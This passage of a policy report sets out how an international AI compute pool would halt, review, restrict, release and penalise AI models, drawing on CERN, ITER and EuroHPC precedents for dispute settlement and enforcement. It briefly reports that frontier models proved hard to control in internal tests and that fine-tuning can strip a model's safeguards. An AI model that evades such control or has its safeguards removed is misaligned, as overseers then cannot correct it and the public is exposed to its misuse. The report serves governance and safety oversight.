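1. **Result.** The testers send the records to the safety body and the developer on the same day.
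2. **Provisional halt.** The duty officer stops training and freezes the weights. The halt also covers steps that are hard to undo, such as copying the model, giving it passwords or using its output to train another model. Like any emergency stop, it lapses after 72 hours unless the safety body confirms it.
3. **Safety case.** The developer has ten working days to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It can ask for more time, but the halt continues.
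4. **Independent review.** Two specialists from countries other than the sponsor's and one outside evaluator try to break the argument. They have ten working days, and a late review also leaves the halt in place.
5. **Decision.** The safety body chooses an outcome and publishes its reasons. A developer can challenge the decision, but it stays in force in the meantime.

A safety case has to be about a particular use, because it is almost impossible to prove that a model is safe in general. Reviewers can test a narrower claim, such as "forty named researchers can safely question the model on isolated machines". The developer might argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability and that the test result was a mistake, or it might accept the result and argue that its safeguards would stop a determined user. In the second case, reviewers should try to break the safeguards, because a description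 of them proves little.

Companies already make arguments of this kind, but they also judge those arguments themselves. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August because of its possible cyber abilities, while Anthropic published 186 pages of analysis and concluded that its own models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards described there. The two companies may both have been right about their own models, but in a pool neither would have made the final decision.

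| Outcome | When it is suitable | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A test error explains the result | They go back to the team |
| Continue with safeguards | The ability is real, but the team can contain it while training goes on | They move to the isolated section, with more frequent tests |
| Restrict | The model is useful and the safeguards work only under the pool's control | They stay at the pool, and approved people use the model there |
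| Stop | Further training would add danger and no safeguard is convincing | They stay frozen until the safety body chooses to store or delete them |
| Store | Investigators or safety researchers will need the model | They go offline in encrypted form |
| Delete | The risk of theft is greater than any likely use | Staff wipe every copy, including partly trained versions |

Deleting the model destroys the evidence of how the ability arose. It also gives limited protection if the training data and settings survive, because anyone with enough computing time could repeat the run. For the 100-billion-weight model, that would cost a little over €8 million, which a state could afford. The safety body should therefore protect the data and settings as carefully as the weights. It should also wait 30 days before deleting anything, because deletion is the only outcome it cannot reverse.

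### Internal use

A gate that applies only to release would miss much of the danger. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic had no plans to sell but that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far stronger than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

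In a compute pool, "internal" use could involve thousands of people from eight countries. Three internal uses should need the safety body's approval once a model is over a threshold:

- **Work as an agent.** The model may run programs only on isolated machines.
- **Work on the pool's own systems.** The model may not write or review code for the scheduler, the logs or the access controls, because a hidden flaw there could defeat every other safeguard.
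- **Generating training data.** A smaller model that learns from a restricted model's output should go through the same tests before its weights leave the pool.

These limits will annoy researchers, who will want to use their best model for everything. The safety body can relax the limits one at a time as evidence builds up, which it could not do once the model had been released.

### Open weights, licences or a service

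The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint provides for all three main ways developers can share a finished model, so that the form of access can depend on the model.

| | Who holds the weights | Can the pool withdraw access? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | The pool | Yes, at once | Somebody has to pay for the machines |
| Licensed weights | Named institutions | In law, but not reliably in practice | One leak makes the model public |
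| Open weights | Anyone | No | Users can remove the safeguards |

Licensing a model is closer to releasing it openly than to offering it as a service, because the weights can leak from any institution that holds them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and a copy was circulating publicly about a week later. If 50 institutions hold a model and each has an independent 2 percent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 64 percent.

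Offering a model as a service keeps the most control over it, provided customers cannot retrain it freely. Gomes points out that Qi and colleagues used ten training examples to remove a model's safeguards through a company's paid fine-tuning service as well as on downloaded weights.

Staged release begins with forms of access that can be withdrawn and leaves publishing the weights, which cannot be undone, until last. A model might spend three months with trusted testers and six months as a service for verified organisations before anyone considers publication. Defenders can use that time to fix the flaws the model finds. The delay helps little if nobody acts on the testers' reports, so the safety body should specify what it needs to learn from each stage.

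### Should publicly funded models be open?

Many scientists would expect a "CERN for AI" to publish its results, as CERN's convention requires, and with good reason. Open weights let others check the work and give taxpayers something they have paid for. Small firms and poorer countries gain the most from a model they can adapt.

Gomes adds a safety argument for openness. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs, so open weights are often the only way for other countries to run an advanced model on their own terms. If these countries cannot get such a model legally, Gomes expects them to turn to less supervised suppliers. Gomes cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools.

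This evidence shows that people evade broad restrictions on useful technology. It gives less reason to publish the few models that can break into defended networks, since most people who want a good translator or coding assistant do not need such a model. Gomes also distinguishes restricting access without offering an alternative from combining restrictions with monitored, subsidised access, which should keep more users where auditors can check their use. A compute pool is well placed to provide that access.

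CERN's rule also allows for delay. Its large experiments publish their findings quickly but, under a 2020 policy, begin to release their data only about five years after collecting it. A pool could similarly treat findings differently from the models that produced them. The example pool's treaty could require developers to publish their methods and results, but let them publish their weights only if the model is not over a threshold. The safety body would have to justify each restriction in public and review it every six months. Tier 3 covers only about 100 of the pool's 2,000 projects a year, so the exception would not affect most teams.

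Methods can be dangerous too. If a paper explains exactly how to produce a restricted ability, the safety body should be able to ask for those details to be removed, but not the finding that the ability exists.

### Copies held by member states

A government that has paid for a fifth of a facility may expect a copy of the models it produces. The most useful precedent is the Treaty of Almelo, signed in 1970, in which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop gas centrifuges together. These machines enrich uranium for power stations, but can also enrich it further for bombs. A company, Urenco, runs the plants. A Joint Committee of the three governments controls security and any transfer of the technology to another country, and each government has a veto.

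The arrangement has lasted for more than fifty years, through changes of government and disputes over exports. Its one disastrous failure came in the 1970s, when joint control over official transfers did not stop A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, from stealing centrifuge designs and taking them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

A later addition to the Almelo system is more instructive for AI. Under a 2005 treaty, France's enrichment company uses the centrifuges as "black boxes", which its staff may run but not open. A member of a compute pool could use a restricted model on the same terms, through the pool's service and without holding the weights. Secrecy matters even more for a model than for a centrifuge, because stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas Pakistan needed years and an industrial programme to turn the stolen centrifuge designs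 into working machines.

The example pool could apply three rules to copies:

- Members may keep copies of any unrestricted model, and the pool keeps a register of who has them.
- No member receives the weights of a restricted model unless the safety body approves the transfer and all eight governments agree to it.
- One encrypted backup sits outside the host country. The key exists in eight parts, one for each member, and any five of them can open it.

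The backup protects the members if the host state seizes the site, and the divided key prevents any one member from using the backup alone. It is harder to deal with a model that passed its tests, went to several national laboratories and then crossed a threshold because someone built better tools for it. The pool can demand that the laboratories return or destroy their copies, but nobody can prove that a government has not kept one. Tier 3 weights should therefore stay at the pool for six months after the final test, even when the result is good.

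### A borderline case

Suppose the university group that wants to help software maintainers has finished training its flaw-finding model, which has 100 billion weights. In the full test, the model takes control of a network in two of 300 attempts. The testers find that they had left a password in an open file by mistake in one of the two. The other success is genuine, and no downloadable model has passed the test, so the model is over the threshold by a single attempt.

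The duty officer freezes the weights that afternoon, and the safety body confirms the halt two days later. The halt leaves no machines idle because training is over. Ten working days after the result, the group submits its safety case and asks to publish the weights. The group argues that one success in 300 is negligible, that the defenders of a real network would notice hundreds of failed attacks, and that volunteer maintainers cannot afford a commercial tool.

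The reviewers agree about the maintainers but not about the risk. At the observed success rate of one in 300, an attacker would need about 690 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one break-in, which would cost €69,000 in computing time. The attacker could also spread the attempts over hundreds of companies, so that each saw only a few. The observed rate is also compatible with a true rate as high as 1.8 percent. The reviewers then fine-tune a copy of the model on the record of the successful attempt, as anyone could do with open weights, and it succeeds in four of the next 100 attempts.

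The safety body restricts the model. The group may offer it as a service to maintainers who can show they are responsible for the code they submit. The service reports each flaw and suggests a repair, but does not write a working attack. Running ten copies on 40 accelerators would use about 350,000 GPU-hours a year, worth €700,000, which comes out of the central awards. The safety body will review the case in six months, and the group may publish the weights if a downloadable model has passed the same test by then.

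Some maintainers will lose out. A volunteer who looks after an old but widely used program under a pseudonym may be unable to prove their role, and will have to ask a verified colleague to submit the code. The sponsoring government also loses something, because its cyber agency had asked for a copy of the model. The government can still use the service to check software it maintains, on the same terms as everyone else.

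## Settling disputes

When the safety body halts or restricts a team's model, the team will often think the decision is wrong, and the government that sponsors it may agree. If they have no fair way to challenge the decision, they may resort to unfair pressure, such as holding up the next budget.

Founders need to plan for disputes between two members, and for disputes between the facility and a member, a user or its own staff.

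| Dispute | CERN | ITER | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member against member | Council's good offices, then the International Court of Justice | Consultation, then mediation; anything binding needs both sides' consent | EU courts |
| Member against facility | Arbitration, but only over immunities | Same as between members | EU courts |
| User or contractor against facility | Arbitration under the contract | Arbitration under the contract | EU courts or the European Ombudsman |
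| Staff against employer | International Labour Organization's tribunal | International Labour Organization's tribunal | EU courts |

A third party that offers good offices brings the two sides together without judging who is right. A mediator also proposes a solution, which either side can reject. Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties choose, and their ruling is binding.

### Disputes that involve member states

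Member states must take a dispute over the CERN Convention to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court in The Hague, if the CERN Council's good offices fail to settle it, unless the states agree on another method (Slovenia's ratification law, Uradni list RS, *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske organizacije za jedrske raziskave*, 2025). The convention sets no deadline for the Council's efforts. Under a similar clause in the European Patent Convention, a state can go to the ICJ after six months without agreement (EPO, *Part XII*).

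Only states can be parties to a case at the International Court of Justice, so a member could not sue CERN there. The 2004 protocol lets a member and CERN take each other to arbitration, but only over the protocol itself. A member that thought CERN's managers had broken the convention would have to persuade the Council to act.

Article 25 of the ITER Agreement, which appears in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), covers disputes among members and with the organisation. The parties first meet to look for a solution. Either can then request mediation by the chair of the ITER Council, or by a representative of an uninvolved member if the chair's country is a party. The mediation must begin within 30 days and end within another 60, and the mediator then recommends a solution that the parties are free to reject.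 Arbitration follows only if both sides agree, so a member that benefits from delay can refuse it.

EuroHPC is an EU body, so the EU courts in Luxembourg can make binding rulings on most disputes about it. EuroHPC's 2021 regulation gives them authority over hosting agreements, staff cases and damage that staff cause. The Council of the European Union also requires them to have authority over gigafactory hosting agreements. EU law calls the relevant contract term an "arbitration clause", even though it sends disputes to a court. EU member states can also sue one another in Luxembourg, but only about half a dozen such cases have reached judgment since the 1950s.

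### Immunity and the duty to offer another remedy

Nobody can sue CERN or ITER in national courts without the organisation's consent, except in narrow cases such as traffic accidents. This immunity stops one country's judges from controlling an organisation that belongs to many countries. It would also leave an unpaid contractor with no way to claim the money if the organisation offered no alternative to the courts.

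In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two programmers working at the European Space Agency wanted German courts to recognise them as its employees, but the courts refused because of the agency's immunity. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the refusal, largely because the programmers could have gone to the agency's independent appeals board. In 2009 Belgium's highest court upheld a ruling that denied immunity to a defence organisation, the Western European Union, because its appeals board was not independent enough. But immunity does not always depend on another remedy being available. In 2013 the human rights court upheld the UN's immunity against a claim by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though the relatives had no other remedy.

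Under its 2004 protocol, CERN must provide a "timely, fair, impartial and binding" way to settle private disputes, including through arbitration clauses in its written contracts. ITER Organization's *Settlement of disputes* describes similar clauses and gives the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) as an example of an arbitration body. Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that supplies Europe's share of ITER, also provides for mediation if both sides want it (*Terms of Reference on Mediation*).

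Users have weaker rights than contractors. A team whose experiment CERN rejects usually has no contract to base a claim on. If EuroHPC rejects an application, the applicant can complain to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding, or go to the EU's General Court. But EuroHPC is not liable for how a supercomputing centre operates its machine, so a user whose job the centre wrongly stopped would probably have to sue the centre under national law.

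The example pool is a company and has no immunity, so a judge in the host country could suspend a safety halt within hours. The treaty should protect safety decisions from national courts but leave ordinary matters, such as unpaid bills, to those courts. The pool should then give its users another good way to challenge safety decisions. It should also protect safety-body employees who lose their jobs after an unpopular halt. If the treaty made the safety body an international organisation, that body could apply to use the International Labour Organization's tribunal, as ITER did.

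### How members have settled disputes in practice

Governments have usually settled their disputes by bargaining. The International Court of Justice has never heard a case under the CERN Convention, and there is no public record of a mediation under ITER's Article 25. Staff bring formal complaints much more often, and the International Labour Organization's tribunal has decided dozens of them against CERN.

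The choice of ITER's site is the best-documented example. In December 2003 the EU, China and Russia supported Cadarache in France, while Japan, the United States and South Korea supported Rokkasho in Japan. A ministerial meeting failed to break the tie, and the EU threatened to go ahead without Japan. The partners chose Cadarache in June 2005, after the EU and Japan agreed on what the losing side would receive. Japan would pay about a tenth of the construction cost but get about a fifth of the contracts and staff posts. It could also propose the first Director-General, and the EU would help pay for fusion research facilities in Japan.

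Article 25 did not exist yet, so this case alone does not show that members avoid it. But they also bargained in 2010, when it was available, after the estimated cost of Europe's share had risen from €2.7 billion to €7.2 billion. The EU capped its contribution at €6.6 billion, and the ITER Council approved a new schedule and replaced the Director-General at the same meeting.

Bargaining works well for contracts, posts and money, which governments can divide, but it is a poor way to settle a dispute over a safety halt. If a government could trade its budget vote for the release of a halted model, the decision to release the model would no longer depend on how dangerous it is.

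### Seventeen days against three and a half years

A EuroHPC case shows how long the formal route can take. In April 2022 a consortium of 11 organisations applied for a grant to develop biomedical simulations. EuroHPC refused in August because the proposal scored 8 out of 15, below the minimum of 10. The consortium asked for a review, which EuroHPC rejected the following April. Three of the members then sued, and the General Court (2026) dismissed their case in February 2026.

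| Procedure | Time | Equivalent in 17-day training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation at ITER | Up to 90 days | 5 |
| EuroHPC's review of the refused grant | 207 days | 12 |
| Typical ICC arbitration | About two years | 43 |
| EuroHPC's refusal to the court's judgment | 1,273 days | 75 |

The dispute was about a grant, but an applicant who was refused computing time would go to the same court. EuroHPC's own review covered procedural errors but not the merits of the applicants' proposal. The court asked only whether the applicants had shown the experts' scientific assessment to be implausible, and would not substitute its own.

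Because these procedures are so slow, whether the halt stays in force during a dispute matters more than who wins. If a challenge suspended the halt, the team would finish the 100-billion-weight model long before a ruling. If the halt stays in force and the ruling takes two years, the model will be obsolete even if the team wins.

Other fields have faster procedures. The ICC's 2021 rules give an emergency arbitrator 15 days to order temporary measures. At the Olympic Games, sports arbitrators are on site and normally rule within 24 hours. British construction law lets either side take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. Both sides must obey the ruling at once but can challenge it in court afterwards. DFAT's *Australia-UAE CEPA Chapter 25 Dispute Settlement*, part of a trade treaty, classes disputes as urgent if they concern goods that quickly lose their value,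 such as fresh food. Computing time is similar because unused GPU-hours cannot be stored.

### Obey first, argue afterwards

In the example pool, a team would obey a halt immediately and could then challenge it before a panel that rules quickly. The pool would keep a list of 24 people who have worked as AI evaluators, security engineers or judges. None could work for the pool, its users or a member government. Two technical experts and one lawyer from the list would hear each case.

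| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 working days after the safety body confirms the halt | The team or its sponsoring government files a challenge |
| 1 working day after filing | The panel's secretary draws three people by lot, leaving out citizens of the countries involved |
| 2 working days after filing | The safety body hands over its complete file |
| 5 working days after filing | The panel rules and publishes its reasons |

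Short filing deadlines are workable. In January 2026, Eurostars, a multinational research funding programme, cut the time allowed for challenging a rejection to 12 days, according to Eureka's *Eurostars redress procedure guidelines* (2026). A team whose work has been halted also knows its own model and has a strong reason to file quickly. Applicants wrongly rejected by an identity check could use the same panel, with a longer deadline.

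The panel would have broader powers than the General Court used in the EuroHPC case. It could examine the technical evidence and repeat the test that led to the halt. But it could not restart a job, because an error could be irreversible. If the panel found a serious flaw, the safety body would have two working days to vote again without repeating that flaw, and the halt would lapse unless three members supported it. A member who ignored the ruling could be dismissed for misconduct.

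EU law limits what such a panel may decide. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice found that Ireland had broken EU law by suing the United Kingdom before an outside tribunal over a nuclear plant at Sellafield, because the dispute partly concerned EU rules. The panel should therefore apply only the pool's own safety rules and leave questions about the AI Act to the EU courts.

### Compensation in computing time

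A halt would be wrongful if a competent tester would have rejected the evidence at the time, or if a procedural error changed the result. A reasonable halt would not be wrongful just because later tests showed it to be unnecessary. Otherwise the safety body might wait for certainty while a dangerous model continued to train.

A halted team keeps its unused GPU-hours and gets its lost days back. It still loses any work since the last saved copy of the model, and it pays salaries while it waits. For a wrongful halt, the pool could replace the lost work in full and add 10 percent of the hours the job would have used during the halt. A ten-day halt of a run on half the machines would give:

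- Hours the job would have used: 10,000 accelerators × 24 hours × 10 days = 2.4 million GPU-hours.
- Extra hours: 2.4 million × 10 percent = 240,000 GPU-hours, worth €480,000.

The pool could reserve 1 percent of its yearly capacity, or 1.75 million GPU-hours, which would cover seven such awards. The hours should not come from the safety body's budget, because the body would then keep more of its budget by ignoring warnings.

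Compensating companies with computing time also avoids a vote on extra funding. At ITER, for example, the members must agree unanimously to pay more if compensation for damage exceeds the available budget and insurance. But extra GPU-hours cannot restore a company's lead if a competitor releases a similar model during the halt. Companies would have to accept that risk in their contracts, and some will prefer a commercial cloud.

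### Could rivals abuse the rule?

Obeying first gives a rival something to gain even from a false accusation. A government that reports an invented danger could delay a competitor by ten days and lose nothing when the panel rejects its claim. Several safeguards would make this harder:

- Governments can report concerns, but only the safety body or the director can order a halt. A report leads to a test, and the halt must rest on the result or on other evidence the staff have checked.
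- Testers do not learn which country or company the model belongs to, where it is possible to hide this.
- A safety-body member with a recent link to a competing project cannot vote.
- A government that knowingly makes a false report repays the compensation from its national computing time and is named in the ruling.

The repayment is a weak deterrent for a large member. The member with a 30 percent share has 21 million GPU-hours of national time a year, so repaying 240,000 would use about 1 percent. Public embarrassment would probably matter more, and repeated abuse could eventually lead to expulsion.

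Statistics will seldom be enough to identify abuse. Suppose the safety body orders 20 halts in five years, and five of them affect a country that sponsors 10 percent of the projects. Chance alone would produce five or more about 4 percent of the time, and with eight countries, one may well appear to have been singled out even if the body is impartial. The panel will therefore usually have to judge each case on its own evidence.

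These safeguards leave some room for abuse, but letting work continue during a challenge would be worse, because any team could then file a complaint and finish a dangerous model before the dispute was settled.

### Evidence that one side cannot see

The applicants in the EuroHPC case said that the evaluators had treated competing proposals more generously. EuroHPC had given them only parts of the other evaluation reports, and none of the proposals, partly to protect commercial interests. The court rejected the claim, in part because the applicants had not shown that the winning proposals were comparable to theirs. A team whose work was halted would have the same difficulty proving that a rival's model got an easier test, so the panel should read both files itself.

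Some evidence, such as the record of a working cyberattack, will be too dangerous to hand over. The team could choose a vetted specialist to read it on the pool's isolated machines and question the testers. British courts use a similar system in national security cases, where a "special advocate" sees secret evidence on behalf of someone who cannot. The advocate generally cannot discuss the evidence with that person afterwards, which makes it hard to find an innocent explanation. The team should therefore always get a written summary detailed enough to respond to, including the ability found, the type of test and the number of successes.

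Governments may also refuse to reveal intelligence. CERN's convention lets a member withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. The pool's members should keep that right, but the panel should ignore any evidence it cannot examine. This rule would rarely weaken the case for a halt based on a test, because the panel can repeat the test. The rule matters more when a halt is based on a claim that a user secretly works for a foreign state. If the only proof comes from a source that a government will not disclose, the halt could fail even if the claim is true.

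### A halt that seems to help a competitor

Suppose a company from the 15 percent member is using half of the pool to train a 100-billion-weight coding model. At the halfway check, the model breaks into a test network. The company had agreed to pause the run if this happened. The duty officer halts training on Monday, and the safety body confirms the halt on Wednesday by three votes to two.

On Thursday the company and its government file a challenge, arguing that the halt protects a competitor. The 30 percent member's national laboratory is training a similar model and had expected to finish about two weeks after the company. It started earlier but is using far fewer machines. One of the three people who voted for the halt left that laboratory eighteen months ago.

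The panel repeats the test 100 times, which takes about a day on 200 accelerators, and the model breaks in twice. The panel also learns from the laboratory's file that the laboratory's model passed the halfway check five weeks earlier, when the testers had weaker tools. The following Thursday the panel rules that the danger is real but that the former laboratory employee should not have voted, and it orders the same test for the laboratory's model.

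The safety body votes again on Monday without that member. One of the two who had opposed the halt changes sides after reading the new results, and the halt stands by three votes to one. The halt would have lapsed if the vote had been two to two. The company gets no extra hours, because the evidence justified the halt, but the pool pays the company's legal costs.

The laboratory's model then breaks into the network three times in 100 attempts, and the duty officer halts it too. The company has lost two weeks, but its competitor now has to meet the same conditions before it can continue.

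## Enforcing the rules and handling withdrawal

A dispute panel's rulings are useful only if the losing side obeys them. Users usually will, because they need the compute pool's machines. Member governments are harder to compel, because the pool depends on their funding and one of them controls the land where it is built.

### Penalties in the founding texts

The founding texts of CERN, ITER and EuroHPC contain few penalties for members, and most of those concern unpaid money.

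| | Loss of votes | Expulsion | Closing the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Automatic once a member owes more than two years' contributions | Two-thirds of all members | Agreement of the members; automatic if fewer than five remain |
| ITER | No rule | No rule | Agreement of all seven members |
| EuroHPC | While a member is in default on its payments | The EU and at least half of the participating states' votes | Automatic if the EU or all the other members leave |

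Under CERN's convention, a member can pay nothing for two full years and still vote. Two-thirds of all members can let a debtor keep its vote if it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. A member can be expelled for failing to meet any of its obligations under the convention, including its debts.

The ITER Agreement, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, has no clause on suspending or expelling a member. All seven members must ratify any amendment, so a country could block the addition of a clause meant to be used against it.

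Under EuroHPC's statutes, the Executive Director sets a deadline for a member that has not paid. If the member misses it, the Governing Board decides whether to revoke its membership. The Commission can cut the EU's contribution if other members fail to pay theirs, but nobody can expel the EU without the Commission's vote. The EU, as the largest funder, can therefore punish the other members much more easily than they can punish it. The Council of the European Union left these rules unchanged when it added the gigafactories.

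None of the three texts has graded penalties, such as losing computing time for six months, for governments that misuse the machines. The founders of a compute pool would have to write their own.

### Unpaid contributions

CERN and EuroHPC are not known to have ever expelled a member or taken away its vote. ITER had no penalty to apply when one member's funding fell far short. For 2008, the US Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the government had requested for ITER. The United States kept its seat and its vote, but its work on components slowed. The other members waited until Congress provided more money the next year.

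The United Nations has a rule like CERN's and a longer record of using it. A country that owes two years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, and this regularly happens to small or poor countries. But in 1964, after the Soviet Union had passed the limit by refusing to pay for peacekeeping, the Assembly went almost a whole session without formal votes to avoid applying the rule. The United States gave up trying to enforce the rule the following year. In 1999 the United States neared the limit itself and paid enough to keep its vote. The automatic penalty influenced even a very powerful member, but only while the others seemed willing to apply it.

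### Russia at CERN and ITER

CERN and ITER treated Russia differently after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and had a five-year cooperation agreement. CERN suspended its observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine (Physics Today, 2024). In June 2022, the CERN Council announced that it intended to end its agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024, according to CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus* (2022). The Council confirmed the decision in December 2023, before the notice deadline, because the agreements would otherwise have renewed automatically (CERN, 2023). Cooperation ended with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024.

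CERN took 33 months to end its cooperation with Russia, even though it expelled nobody and broke no agreement. It gave up Russian money and expertise, according to Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*, but other countries could replace both.

The break was also incomplete. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that the Council kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation near Moscow, although restrictions from March 2022 remain. In a compute pool, a similar exception could let a barred government regain access through an institute on its territory. Staff should check who controls the institute, as they do for companies.

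Russia remains a full member of ITER. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September that Russia still had a role in the project despite EU sanctions. The treaty gives the other members no way to remove Russia, and they also needed its components because finding another manufacturer would have taken years. Russia built one of the ring-shaped magnets around the reactor vessel and is supplying eight of the 24 devices that heat the fuel with microwaves. The magnet reached France a year into the war.

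An expulsion clause might not have changed the outcome. Under a two-thirds rule, five of the seven members would have had to vote against Russia. The EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States had imposed sanctions, but they would also have needed a vote from China or India.

A pool can copy CERN by giving partial members and outside users agreements that expire after two or three years. It can also collect contributions in cash so that, unlike ITER, it doesn't depend on a single member for a vital part.

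### Penalties for users

In the example pool, the evidence needed for a penalty would depend on how hard the penalty is to undo:

| Penalty | Typical breach | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Reporting a new owner late | Record of the missed deadline | One staff member |
| Job stopped | Training on undeclared data | A flag that staff have checked; no proof of intent | Duty officer, then three of the safety body's five members |
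| Allocation withdrawn | A serious or repeated breach | Logs or files showing the breach, and the team's reply | Three of the five members |
| Institution barred for one to five years | Deliberate concealment | Two independent kinds of evidence, and proof that managers knew | Three of the five members, after a hearing before the dispute panel |
| Referral to prosecutors | Stolen weights, forged documents | Reasonable suspicion of a crime | Three of the five members |

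Referring a case to prosecutors requires less evidence than imposing a bar, because prosecutors investigate for themselves and a court decides. The safety body could therefore refer a case at any stage. But training an undeclared model is not usually a crime in itself, so prosecutors would need to rely on an offence such as fraud or unauthorised use of a computer.

Barring an institution can also punish people who did nothing wrong. If one department of a large university hides a project, the bar should cover only that department unless the university's leaders knew.

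### Penalties for members

For governments, the dispute panel would establish the facts and the treaty would fix the penalty. Only expulsion would need a vote.

| Penalty | Trigger | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of national share for six months | The government helped a user break the rules, or hid the breach | Panel finding that officials knew |
| Loss of votes | Payment six months late, or inspectors refused entry for ten days | The pool's accounts, or a signed record of the refusal |
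| Loss of access to restricted models | The government copied a restricted model or used it for a forbidden purpose | Panel finding based on logs or a recovered copy |
| Loss of membership | Seizing machines, or a year without correcting any of the above | Panel finding, then five of the other seven countries |

The accused country should not vote on its own expulsion. If the pool used CERN's two-thirds rule and let all eight countries vote, expulsion would need six votes, and the accused could block it with two allies. If only the other seven voted, expulsion would need five votes, and the accused would need three allies to block it.

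### An undeclared run

Suppose a laboratory backed by the 30 percent member wants to train a large language model without the closest review. It submits one application itself and arranges three more, from a university department, a new company and a research institute. Each applicant asks for 450,000 GPU-hours of the country's national time, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Each project therefore falls in Tier 2, but together they total 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well into Tier 3.

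Each account will train the model on 2,500 accelerators for seven and a half days, and the next account will continue from the last saved copy.

- **Day 8.** The second account loads weights that the first has saved, and the pool's software flags it.
- **Day 9.** Two safety-body employees from different countries open the records. The second application named a public model as its starting point, so the project is outside its clearance.
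- **Day 10.** The duty officer stops the job and freezes all four accounts. The model has used 600,000 GPU-hours, a third of the planned total.
- **Day 13.** Three members of the safety body confirm the stop. In the frozen files, staff have found a plan that lists the four awards as stages of one run and names the ministry official who approved it.
- **Day 27.** The dispute panel rejects the laboratory's challenge and finds that it hid the run with the ministry's knowledge.

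The safety body withdraws the four allocations and bars the laboratory for two years. The country loses its national share for six months, which is 10.5 million GPU-hours worth €21 million. Without the planning file, there would be enough evidence to punish the laboratory but probably not the government.

### If the sponsor is also the host

Detection works the same way if the 30 percent member is the host, but the stop on day 10 may not hold. Host officials could enter the building, disconnect the scheduler and load other software onto the machines. With all 20,000 accelerators, they could finish the remaining 1.2 million GPU-hours in 60 hours, less time than the safety body has to confirm a stop.

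The process would then stall because every remaining step depends on the host. The host's police would have to remove the laboratory's staff, and its prosecutors would have to bring charges. A local court might order the pool's company to reopen the accounts, despite the treaty. The other seven governments would know about the training run from the copy of the logs kept abroad. They could withhold their payments and take away the host's votes, but they would have no way to stop the run.

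The main temptation is probably the other members' unpublished models and data, which a country could not buy, rather than the chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 20,000 would cost about $625 million. A country that can pay 30 percent of the pool's cost might be able to buy a similar cluster.

Split custody protects those models. The pool would encrypt all stored weights, and the machines would need a new key every day from safety-body staff in two other countries. If the connection failed, the machines would erase the weights in their memory. A host that seized the site would find mostly unreadable files, although it might copy a model that was running at the time. It could also install new software and use the chips for its own work, so split custody would not prevent the undeclared run.

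Splitting the pool across several sites would reduce the host's bargaining power. If the example pool had 8,000 accelerators in one country and 6,000 in each of two others, a host that seized the largest site could still finish the run in just over six days. But the other members would keep 12,000 accelerators and could continue without that host. The pool would, however, need three buildings and three security teams, and the links between the machines would be slower.

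The easiest protection is to choose the host carefully. The largest funder should not host the pool, because it would then control both the money and the machines. One of the 10 percent members would be a better choice, with the section for restricted models in another country. A small host has more to lose from a break with the others, though it may also be less able to keep out foreign spies.

### Would members punish their main funder?

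Sceptics argue that no consortium will punish the country that pays most of its bills. If the 30 percent member left the example pool, the others would have to pay 43 percent more to keep it the same size (30 ÷ 70). A country that now pays 5 percent of the cost would pay just over 7 percent. Its government would know this before anyone proposed a penalty, which could make it reluctant to support one.

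The EU's record with its budget rules supports the sceptics. In 2003 its governments suspended the penalty procedure against France and Germany, which had both borrowed more than the rules allowed. A 2011 reform made fines nearly automatic by letting a proposed fine stand unless a large majority voted against it. Yet when Spain and Portugal became liable in 2016, the EU set both fines at zero.

The sceptics are probably right about expulsion. Smaller penalties have a better chance of being applied if nobody has to propose or vote for them. In the example pool, the scheduler would stop accepting jobs on a country's national time as soon as the panel published its finding, and lifting the penalty early would take the votes of five of the other seven countries. The €21 million penalty is also modest. If the 30 percent member contributed the value of its share of the computing time, about €105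 million a year, it would lose a fifth of what it paid for that year and would still have good reasons to stay.

Two financial rules would make the others less afraid of its departure:

- Each member could deposit a year's contribution in a bank outside its own territory. The deposit would give the others time to find a new member or shrink the pool.
- The treaty could cap any country's share. CERN's convention lets the Council limit what a member pays towards a programme. If no country paid more than 20 percent, losing the largest would raise the others' costs by 25 percent instead of 43.

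A cap would also mean finding more members or building a smaller pool. If the founders need one country to pay 30 percent, they should expect that country to get some leniency, and they should refuse to bargain over the safety body's power to stop a job.

### Terms for leaving

| | CERN | ITER | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a member may give notice | Any time, unless it agreed to a minimum period | After the agreement's first ten years; never for the EU, the host member | Any time |
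| When it leaves | End of the following financial year | End of the following financial year | After six months |
| What it still owes | Not stated | Its share of construction, plus decommissioning if it leaves during operation | Commitments made before it gave notice |
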